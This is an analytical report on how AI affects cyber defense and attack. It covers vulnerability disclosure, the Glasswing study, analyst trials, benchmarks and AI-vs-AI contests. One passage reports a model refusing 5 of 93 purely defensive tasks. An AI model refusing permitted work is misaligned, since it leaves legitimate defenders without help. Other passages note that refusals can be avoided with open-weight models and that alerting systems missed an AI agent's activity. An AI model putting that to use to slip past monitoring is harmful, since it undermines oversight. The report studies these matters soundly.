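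There are signs that patches help maintainers more than bare reports do. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF, a part of the Linux kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports in November. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads Linux development, thought that month that the flood of patches might have peaked. He based that on the early stages of one new version, so it is too soon to tell.

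### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic, like OSS-Fuzz, gave maintainers 90 days before it could publish the details of a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports sent from January 1, 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

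Anthropic's reason is that different finders are now more likely to find the same flaw, so a flaw doesn't stay secret for 90 days. In Rescorla's model, disclosing a flaw and its patch is more worthwhile when others are more likely to rediscover the flaw, but the model assumes that a patch exists. If the deadline passes before the maintainer has written one, attackers learn from Anthropic's report about a flaw that users can't yet remove. At least 60% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May still had no known patch in November.

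The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic will negotiate more time for software that is hard to update. It promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. It hadn't enforced the old deadline strictly. It was still withholding details of some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it has now given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

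Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. If a serious report had arrived under the new rules on the first day of the OpenJS pause, and nobody had treated it as an emergency, the volunteers would have returned with 11 days left to write, test and release a fix, and an outside coordinator would already have been involved.

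## Did early access to a strong model help defenders against real attacks?

Counts of findings and fixes measure defenders' work, but researchers also have to look at what attackers did to learn whether that work made anyone safer. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to measure both by treating Project Glasswing as an experiment. He found that companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed and fixed many more flaws, but his data don't yet show that attackers exploited fewer of them.

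### How the comparison works

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. Chinese and Russian companies couldn't get it because Anthropic had already barred them from all its products. Mosk therefore had one group with access and another without.

He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. For his main estimate, he counted each company's flaws in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The comparison is effectively with China, where he had 267 firms, because Russian firms enter only two of the checks and add just ten flaws.

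A difference-in-differences estimate compares how much disclosures changed after the launch at the 13 Glasswing firms with how much they changed at the Chinese firms. This accounts for the rise in disclosures outside Glasswing and for the gap that existed before the launch, when a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

In an invented example, firms with access to the model go from disclosing 30 flaws a month to 90, while firms without it go from 4 to 6. Disclosures triple in the first group and grow by half in the second, so the estimate is that access doubles them (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). That estimate is right only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model, which nobody can observe.

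Mosk used natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. In the example, ln 3 − ln 1.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. His actual estimate was 0.784, which converts to a ratio of e^0.784, or about 2.2. Glasswing firms therefore disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have had they followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per firm each month. A test designed for so few firms gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.4 for this ratio.

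### What the firms found and fixed

The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of flaws that can do above-average damage rose about two and a half times, and disclosures of flaws that an outsider can exploit over the network without a password roughly doubled. The Glasswing firms also disclosed about twice as many flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, which fuzzers don't detect.

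Mosk found no slowdown in the firms' fixes for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws.

These measures cover only disclosed flaws, so they can't show whether a backlog of undisclosed ones is growing. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. Anthropic later put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to only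 about 30,000 CVEs worldwide over those four months. Some of the missing flaws may be in companies' private systems, where flaws usually don't get CVEs, but many are probably still unfixed.

The model also changed where outside researchers worked. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the software of other companies outside China. They were still as likely to report something in a given month. If they moved because the firms' own teams were now finding the flaws first, some of the benefit spread to companies without the model. The shift is small, at about one flaw per researcher every two years even among those who had concentrated on Glasswing software, and part of it may continue a decline that started before the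 launch.

### How far to trust the factor of 2.2

Mosk repeated the estimate in several ways, and the size of the effect varied a lot.

| Comparison | Disclosures multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | 2.2 |
| The same firms, with a method that gives large firms more weight | 3.1 |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms | 1.9 |
| All Chinese firms, separating out the period since Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 |
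| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 1.4 |
| All Chinese firms, pretending the launch was a year earlier | 1.0 |

The last row is reassuring because an imaginary launch should have no effect. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm also changes the result little, so it doesn't depend on Google or Microsoft alone.

The comparison with large non-Chinese firms is the most useful check on the choice of China, because those firms follow similar disclosure rules and can buy the same public AI models. It gives a much smaller effect, which is borderline statistically significant on a standard test. But the comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, and the effect measured against Chinese firms grew later. Mosk ended it there because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more unnamed organizations in June. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organizations in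 April, so some of the 26 comparison firms may have had the model all along, which would make its effect look smaller.

Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. These rules wouldn't distort a comparison of changes if they stayed the same. If China had tightened them in April 2026, disclosures about Chinese products should have fallen, but they rose from 157 a month to 193. However, Mosk can't rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never reached a public database.

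The kind of Chinese company matters more. Router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK account for a large share of the Chinese flaws. Many entries come from VulDB, an independent catalog whose entries on Chinese products fell from 172 in April to 18 in July before recovering. That dip probably had nothing to do with AI, but it makes the Glasswing firms' growth look bigger by comparison.

Anthropic also chose its partners, which are among the world's largest software makers and have big security teams and products that many outsiders study. Some of the increase in their published flaws came from people who never had the model. Flaws published by the partners' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, but reports from outside also rose, from 18 to 54. Relative to Chinese firms, reports from unaffiliated individuals rose by about 75%. Some outsiders had probably started using public AI models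 or become more interested in these firms' software after the publicity. Either would inflate the estimated effect of access to Mythos Preview.

The separate estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion. Glasswing firms began to pull ahead in February, when Anthropic released the model to the public but not to Chinese firms. OpenAI started its own program for trusted defenders in May. It seems safer to read the 2.2 as the combined effect of the best American AI tools and the attention around them, compared with weaker Chinese tools. The effect of Mythos Preview alone is probably smaller.

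### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share can fall without any change in the number of attacks, so the drop doesn't clearly show that defenders benefited.

Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. A model then helps the firms disclose another 1,200 flaws that no attacker would have used. Attackers still exploit only those 14, but the share drops to 0.6%. The extra disclosures alone would therefore produce most of the fall Mosk measured.

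Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. This count is a better guide than the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited, which fell. Mosk himself attributes the lower share to dilution, meaning that the firms disclosed more flaws in total.

The finding that the number didn't change is also weak. Attackers had exploited too few Chinese flaws to test it, so he had to use the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which limits the test to flaws published up to May. His best estimate is that the number fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40%. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

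The number of zero-days, flaws already under attack when the maker discloses them, showed no clear change, at about four a month. Their share of all disclosed flaws fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. That share would fall if defenders were finding flaws before attackers, but dilution affects it even more directly. Companies often learn of a zero-day because they catch someone using it, whereas a flaw found by scanning code is, almost by definition, one that nobody had caught in use. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers have just as many zero-days as before.

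So the zero-day result doesn't answer the objection. Mosk acknowledges that the evidence supports the premise of pre-emption "but not pre-emption itself". A real effect could still appear later, because before April attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026.

Some evidence suggests that the extra flaws weren't harmless. A widely used system for predicting which flaws attackers will exploit rated them as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, though its early scores depend partly on a flaw's documented characteristics. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws available. If so, more disclosures won't necessarily lead to more attacks, but removing flaws won't reduce attacks until the profitable ones become scarce.

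### The same pattern across the industry

Other data show a similar surge in disclosures with little change in early exploitation. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major software organizations published each month. The record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, five times the old record. Across all publishers, Epoch AI's monthly table lists about 2,900 such flaws in March, 8,500 in October and 8,000 in November.

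Epoch AI cautions that more people looking for bugs may explain part of the spike, and Poleg (2026), who tracks 20 large vendors, notes that the rise had begun by February. Neither series can show whether software is getting safer, because each disclosed flaw is one that defenders can now fix but also evidence of how many flaws there were.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws across all software within 31 days in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The number of CVEs, meanwhile, rose 45% from the previous six months. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 flaws in Microsoft's monthly update, two of them already exploited. Marinho (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, counted 418 in the next update, one of them under attack.

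Some counts did change. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by up to 40% in the second quarter. Garrity also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Rapid7 and Garrity's employer both sell services that help customers decide what to patch, so they have some interest in alarming numbers, although Garrity concludes overall that the danger has been overhyped.

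VulnCheck's count of 2 exploited flaws among the 442 credited to Anthropic needs the same care. The two are in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. The exploited share fell from 0.67% (2 of 300) in late September to 0.45% in November only because Anthropic had earned credit for 142 more flaws. Many of those were only weeks old, so attackers had had little time to use them. In Garrity's larger sample of 1,061 AI-found flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. That is about the same rate as for all flaws, so AI-found flaws don't seem unusually dangerous or safe.

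### What a better study would need

The cleanest improvement would be to assign access by lottery. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it could have randomly chosen which of several similar applicants got the model first and published the dates. Researchers could then have compared earlier recipients with later ones, without relying on Chinese router makers as a comparison group.

They would also need private records of every flaw each firm found, how it found it and when it fixed it, because public CVEs leave out the backlog and often don't name the finder. Attack dates need to be more accurate too. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) shows that exploitation dates in public records mostly mark when a catalog listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Mosk used the earliest report he could find, but a flaw that attackers had secretly exploited for months could still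 look unexploited on the day of disclosure. The Glasswing firms also do some of the detection, so an independent source of attack data would help.

Mosk also did not observe whether users installed the patches. *Aftershock* (2026) traced flaws in the Linux kernel to Android phones. In all eight cases where a patch eventually arrived, it took more than 60 days, and in four it took more than 180. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that much of the exploitation seen in companies involves known flaws and slow patching. A study that stops when the maker publishes a fix therefore misses the stage where many attacks happen.

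Finally, the study would have to run much longer. With about four zero-days a month, normal monthly variation would hide a 25% reduction unless researchers had more than two years of data both before and after the launch. Six months would be barely enough to detect a halving. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview during Mosk's study, but over several years they will get models as good, so researchers would also have to record which models attackers and defenders could use and when.

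## How much does AI help people who detect and respond to attacks?

Mosk had to work from public records because Anthropic chose which companies got its model. Researchers who study security analysts can assign the AI at random, and in the few trials that did so, analysts with AI worked considerably faster and were usually more accurate. But companies that sell such tools ran or supported these trials, and the analysts were mostly judging items already flagged as suspicious. AI does much worse at finding intruders nobody has noticed.

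### What a trial with defenders has to get right

In a randomized trial with defenders, analysts with and without the AI get the same kind of cases, and the researcher knows the right answers. A useful trial records recall and precision as well as time, because an analyst who marked every case harmless would be fast but miss every attack.

Participants in a study should resemble the people who will use the tool. That usually means professionals, since a beginner may gain from being told things that a working analyst already knows. But some working analysts are beginners. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on about fourteen months inside a university security operations center (SOC), where students did most of the first checks on alerts. The cases should also be real, because invented attacks tend to be tidier than real ones, and real harmless messages are often stranger than invented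 ones.

The base rate of attacks affects the result even if the tool stays the same. When one email in eight is malicious, a perfect filter saves the analyst from reading seven harmless emails for each malicious one. When half are malicious, it saves the analyst from reading only one. Many security teams work with far lower rates. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. A trial participant there would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find one from a real attack. Only a few of the 87 main studies in their survey had evidence from working security teams.

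### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees of large companies report suspicious emails to their security team, and most of those emails are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that judges each reported email and writes a short explanation. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for Microsoft on 167 analysts from outside the company, about a quarter of whom had less than a year's experience. He assigned them to three groups:

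- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) got the emails that the agent had flagged first, and saw its verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.
- The "blind" group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

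The blind group makes it possible to separate the value of the sorting from the value of the advice.

The emails came from 93 real reports by Microsoft employees, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so to study errors, Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and attached a plausible explanation. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four and cleared 19. The other two had reversed verdicts, so one malicious email was marked harmless and one harmless email was marked malicious. Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85 depending on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email counted four times as much as clearing a harmless one.

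Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. In the product, analysts never see the emails that the agent clears, but participants in the trial read all 25. Bono therefore calculated the 6.5 by combining the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

The calculation also uses the agent's perfect record on the 93 emails. This is weak evidence because only 11 were malicious, and an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent's precision and recall were closer to 80%. With that accuracy, and assuming a fifth of the emails are malicious, Bono gets a gain of 3.1 times. If 30% are malicious, the gain is between 2.0 and 2.6 times.

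About 83% of the gain came from removing the cleared emails from the queue, and about 17% from the verdicts and explanations. A good filter without explanations would therefore have delivered most of the benefit. The control group's queue was in random order, so the trial can't show how much the agent improves on the older, cheaper filters that a company might already use.

### When the AI is wrong

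The trial's most worrying result came from the planted errors. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly call a malicious email harmless missed it 46% of the time, while the control group missed the same kind of email 17% of the time. The agent's verdicts helped when they were right. The aware group cleared 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65% for the control group.

Bono found no clear sign that analysts simply accepted "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group and were about as likely to be fooled by a planted false alarm (54% versus 48%). He concludes that analysts don't need to read emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it.

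If the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails, a team that reads only flagged emails would catch about 0.8 × 0.88 = 70% of the threats, because analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails it flagged. If analysts also read the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the threats the agent missed, which adds 0.2 × 0.54 = 11 percentage points and brings the total to 81%, close to the control group's 79%. On these figures, an imperfect agent saves a lot of time without catching more threats, and hiding the cleared emails may let a few more through. The trial was too small to settle that last point, because the gap between 70% and 79% was not statistically significant.

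Practitioners have similar worries. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. False alarms have long been their main complaint, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about missing attacks because they relied on the AI. Most were happy to use it to write reports and summaries, but a majority rejected it for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents.

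### Other studies of defenders

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, worked with Dropzone AI on a randomized trial of the company's product. The 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about a cloud storage folder and one about failed logins. Those with the product were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second, and their answers were 22% and 29% more accurate. Their reports also stayed detailed, while those of analysts working by hand became 27% less detailed over the study. The association did the analysis and states that Dropzone had no influence on it. Two alerts are a small sample of an analyst's work, and both had already passed a first check.

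In an earlier randomized laboratory experiment by Microsoft, Security Copilot, an assistant that summarizes incidents and suggests responses, cut the time analysts took by 23%. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared the live operations of 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with those of 88 similar ones that hadn't. By the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the others. There was no clear difference in the first two months, and the third-month result was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

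This study wasn't randomized, and the researchers acknowledge that a company might buy Copilot in the same month that it hires more analysts. They left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include many of the serious ones. They measured how quickly analysts closed incidents, not whether they closed them correctly.

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), analyzed ten months of data from the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts could ask ChatGPT-4 questions during their normal work. They asked a little over 3,000 questions, or about seven per analyst each month. Only 4% were requests for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Analysts mostly wanted help reading technical data, editing text or understanding malicious code. The study had no control group, so it can't estimate how much the model helped them.

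How much AI helps may depend on a person's skill. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day capture-the-flag contest. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with AI worked about four times as fast, while weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. The contest also tested general security skills, many of them offensive, so its results are only indirect evidence about defenders.

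### The trial with attackers

The best comparable study on the attacking side comes from RAND, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to test people below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills.

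Most of the effects were not statistically significant, but that isn't evidence that AI gave no help. If a trial had 40 people in each group and about half of them succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, so the trial could miss an 18-point gain. Aguirre and colleagues saw the strongest gains for novices on the first questions of each chain. They think AI helped novices get started and keep going more than it helped with later steps. Refusals also got in the way. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts.

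| Study | Participants | Random assignment? | Interest in the result | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | Yes | Microsoft tested its own product | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | Yes | Dropzone supported a test of its own product | 45–61% faster, 22–29% more accurate |
| Bono and colleagues | 177 organizations | No | Microsoft studied its own product | Incidents resolved about 30% faster by month three |
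| CSIRO | 45 analysts | No control group | eSentire ran the trial in its own centers | No estimate of uplift |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | No | It ran the contest and sells training | Elite teams faster, weaker teams slower |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 would-be attackers | Yes | None in a particular product | Mostly no significant uplift |

Microsoft's 6.5 and RAND's weak results don't together show that AI favors defenders, because they are in different units. Microsoft's figure is a ratio of threats found per minute, and RAND's is a change in the share of people who finish an attack, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

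Converting the units wouldn't solve the problem, because the tasks also differ. Bono measured one short judgment that analysts repeat all day. Aguirre and colleagues measured whole operations, in which help with one step matters only if the attacker also completes the others. If a security team spends 5% of its hours on reported emails, working through them 6.5 times as fast would free only about 4% of its time.

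The studies also differed in their participants and models. Working analysts used a product built for their task, while the would-be attackers used general-purpose models that often refused to help. A criminal could avoid those refusals by running an open-weight model. The RAND trial ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack on its own. A novice who can hand the whole job to an agent doesn't need to learn the steps that RAND's participants failed at, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help novices.

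### Agents working alone

Several benchmarks remove the human analyst and test whether an agent can investigate by itself. They differ in how much the agent knows at the start:

| Test | What the agent starts with | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Boss of the SOC | Questions about a known attack, often with earlier answers | 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| CyberSOCEval, malware part | A record of one malicious program and multiple-choice questions | 34% of questions |
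| ExCyTIn-Bench | One alert and a question about what happened | 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SecRespond | A copy of a compromised computer's disk, with alerts | 72.4% on average (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw logs and no question | 3.8% of malicious events (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The first row covers the contest that Kassianik and colleagues used. Claude Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 attempts there, even though the work was purely defensive.

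*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, counts an answer as right only if the model chooses every correct option, out of as many as ten, and no others. This strict scoring and the age of the models partly explain the low scores. In *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, SentinelOne objects that the benchmark turns defenders' tasks into exams. SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike, but the objection is reasonable, since no analyst receives a list of possible answers.

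*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents answer questions by searching 57 tables of logs from a fictional company that had suffered eight simulated attacks. A correct answer earned 1 point. An agent that missed the answer but reported the step just before it earned 0.4, and each earlier step was worth 40% of the next. The best agent's score of 0.606 includes this partial credit, so it fully answered fewer than 61% of the questions.

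The most realistic of these tests is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked ten cloud computers, saved a copy of each disk, and asked 23 models to work out what had happened and write a cleanup plan. No model found and planned repairs for every problem on any of the ten computers. The models were good at following up alerts but often missed changes that had triggered none. On average, they detected 75.4% of items such as malicious files and processes, but only 58.8% of the persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an intruder return even after the malicious program is removed. All the models were better at detecting problems than at planning repairs, by 34.7 points in the case of GPT-5.5. Other AI models graded the plans, and nobody tested whether the repairs would work.

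*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave the agents the least help. Each agent searched between 75,000 and 135,000 log records for malicious events, with no hint of where to look. To pass, it had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack, and no model did. A human analyst doesn't need to find every event, because one good lead can open an investigation, so the 3.8% is less bad than it looks. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average of 46% for the same model, which must come from a more lenient measure.

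The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells AI for security teams and claims 95% accuracy for its own system, according to SecurityBrief. Simbian also concludes from its results that defense is harder than offense, which goes too far because the models' high attack scores come from different tests.

Agents probably do worse the less they know at the start, but the benchmarks use different models and scoring rules, so comparing their scores in the table can't prove this. *SecRespond* provides better evidence, because the same agents did well on problems that had raised an alert and poorly on those that hadn't. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

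### The UK government's trials on its own systems

Two British teams tried AI on systems that the government uses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in 2026 in which staff from nine public bodies used AI models to search the government's public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding. One flaw let an outsider run commands on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment.

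The Centre says that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched the high-risk ones they judged exploitable, but it doesn't say how many that was. It also notes that other safeguards already covered some of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* goes further and reports that the government patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. The £13,000 leaves out staff time, although people had to check what the agents produced. One team ran ordinary scanning tools first and passed the results to a model. It could have estimated the uplift by counting the flaws the scanners had missed, but the Centre doesn't give that count.

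The AI Security Institute spent two weeks attacking a test copy of its own cloud research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares the three methods the institute's engineers used. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest to set up but took the most staff time overall, because senior engineers had to sort through many exaggerated reports. Running an agent inside the system, or having a researcher guide a model step by step, gave fewer but more useful results. Both of these methods uncovered a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found the chain for less than £150, and the engineers have since fixed it.

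The exercise also tested the institute's alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. The institute did not test whether an analyst would have picked out those alerts in time to stop the agent.

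## What do contests that score attack and defense together show?

The email trial and the simulated break-ins can't be compared because their tasks and units differed. An attack-defense contest scores attack and defense in the same match. Each team gets its own copy of the same flawed server, tries to break into the other teams' copies, repairs its own, and loses points when its services stop working. These contests haven't yet shown a clear advantage for AI attackers or AI defenders. In the best-documented study, the result depends on what counts as a successful defense. Newer models have mostly competed in events that score only one side.

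Most hacking contests use a puzzle format called Jeopardy, in which teams earn points for each flag they find in a set of published challenges. No opponent fights back, and there is no penalty for breaking a practice system. AI has come close to solving every challenge at some of these events. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that an AI system from Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges at a San Francisco contest in 2026 and placed first of 688 teams, although 15 other teams also got the maximum score. That result is little evidence of whether the system could keep a server running under attack.

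Attack-defense matches are appealing for measuring uplift because the same model can play both roles on the same software, under the same time limit. This prevents either role from looking better just because it had a newer model or an easier system.

DARPA tried the format with machines long before language models could hack. In its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven automated systems competed for more than eight hours without human help. DARPA (2016) challenged them to find and patch flaws within seconds in custom software that nobody had analyzed before. As Shapira explains, a repair that stopped an attack but broke the service could lower a machine's score, so no team could win by switching off everything suspicious. A system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. The scores ranked the machines against one another, so they don't show whether attack or defense was easier.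 DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge had no attacking opponents.

### Twenty-three matches between identical AI teams

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used the format to compare attack and defense directly. They ran 23 matches on a platform run by the training company Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two AI teams received identical Linux machines, and each team had one agent attacking and one defending. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The defender could log in to its own machine with full privileges, while the attacker got only the opponent's network address.

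A team earned 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read, 200 for one that only the administrator could read, and up to 200 for keeping its services available. The researchers also recorded what each of the 46 teams achieved, whatever its score:

| What counts as success | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack:** got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| **Attack:** captured the user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
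| **Attack:** captured the administrator's flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| **Defense:** opponent never got in | 33 | 71.7% |
| **Defense:** found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| **Defense:** patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| **Defense:** patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| **Defense:** did both, and opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues first compared the rate of getting in (28.3%) with the rate of patching a flaw (54.3%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gave a p-value of 0.019, which means a gap at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the two rates were equal.

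The defenders' lead disappeared when the researchers also required the service to stay up, with defenders succeeding 23.9% of the time, slightly less often than attackers (p = 0.81). When the researchers also required that nobody broke in, the defenders' success rate fell to 15.2% (p = 0.21). They conclude that neither role had a significant advantage under realistic conditions, and offer this as a counterpoint to theoretical claims that AI favors attackers.

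### Why the definition decides the result

The researchers made the definition of defense stricter but kept the easiest definition of attack, getting in at all. If an attack counts only when it ends in full control of the machine, attackers succeeded once and defenders met the strictest standard seven times, a gap with a p-value of about 0.06 on the same test. If a defense counts whenever the opponent doesn't get in, defense leads by 43 percentage points. So defenders can be 43 points ahead or 13 points behind in the same 23 matches, depending on how success is defined.

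The right definition of a successful defense depends on what the owner stands to lose. A hospital that can't treat patients without its records system should count lost uptime as a failure. A company worried about stolen customer data may need to treat an intruder's first access to its systems as a failed defense. Balassone and colleagues note that some agents reached databases or passwords without capturing a flag.

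The simpler measures are also weak evidence of how well the defenders protected their machines. Of the 33 teams whose opponents never got in, 16 hadn't patched anything, so no patch had stopped their opponents. Patching had no visible benefit either. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). That is too few machines to show that patching made things worse. Some machines probably had flaws that were easy for both sides to find, and some defenders may have patched too late or fixed a different flaw from the one the attacker used.

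Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that didn't patch. Defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login. Teams also had downtime without patching. In one match, neither team found a flaw, patched anything or broke into the other's system, yet they scored 0 and 40 of the 200 points for availability.

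### What the draws and the small sample mean

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of those both teams kept full availability and captured nothing. Attack points decided only one of the other 11 matches. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of those wins to captured flags, but in two of the three, both teams captured the same flag and availability decided the winner. In the third, the attacking agent found a password in a leftover file of old commands, logged in, and used a badly configured program to take full control.

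A match could also end in a draw when one team had done much better than the other. In one such match, a team's defender found and fixed three flaws, including a debugging tool that anyone on the network could use to run commands. Its attacker broke into the other machine through another of those flaws but did not capture a flag, and the match ended 200–200.

Both teams ran the same model, so luck should decide who wins. But Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches. If the teams were equally good, one or the other would win at least 9 of 11 about once in 15 tries. The researchers didn't randomize the order or settings of the agents, so a difference in setup could have contributed.

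The sample is too small to show that attack and defense were equal. Under the strictest definition, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in the defenders' favor to 30 points in the attackers' favor. A study would need roughly 150 teams, about three times the 46 in this sample, to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 13 points. The 46 teams also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the two teams in each match faced the same machine and three machines came up twice. The researchers couldn't run more matches because Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025.

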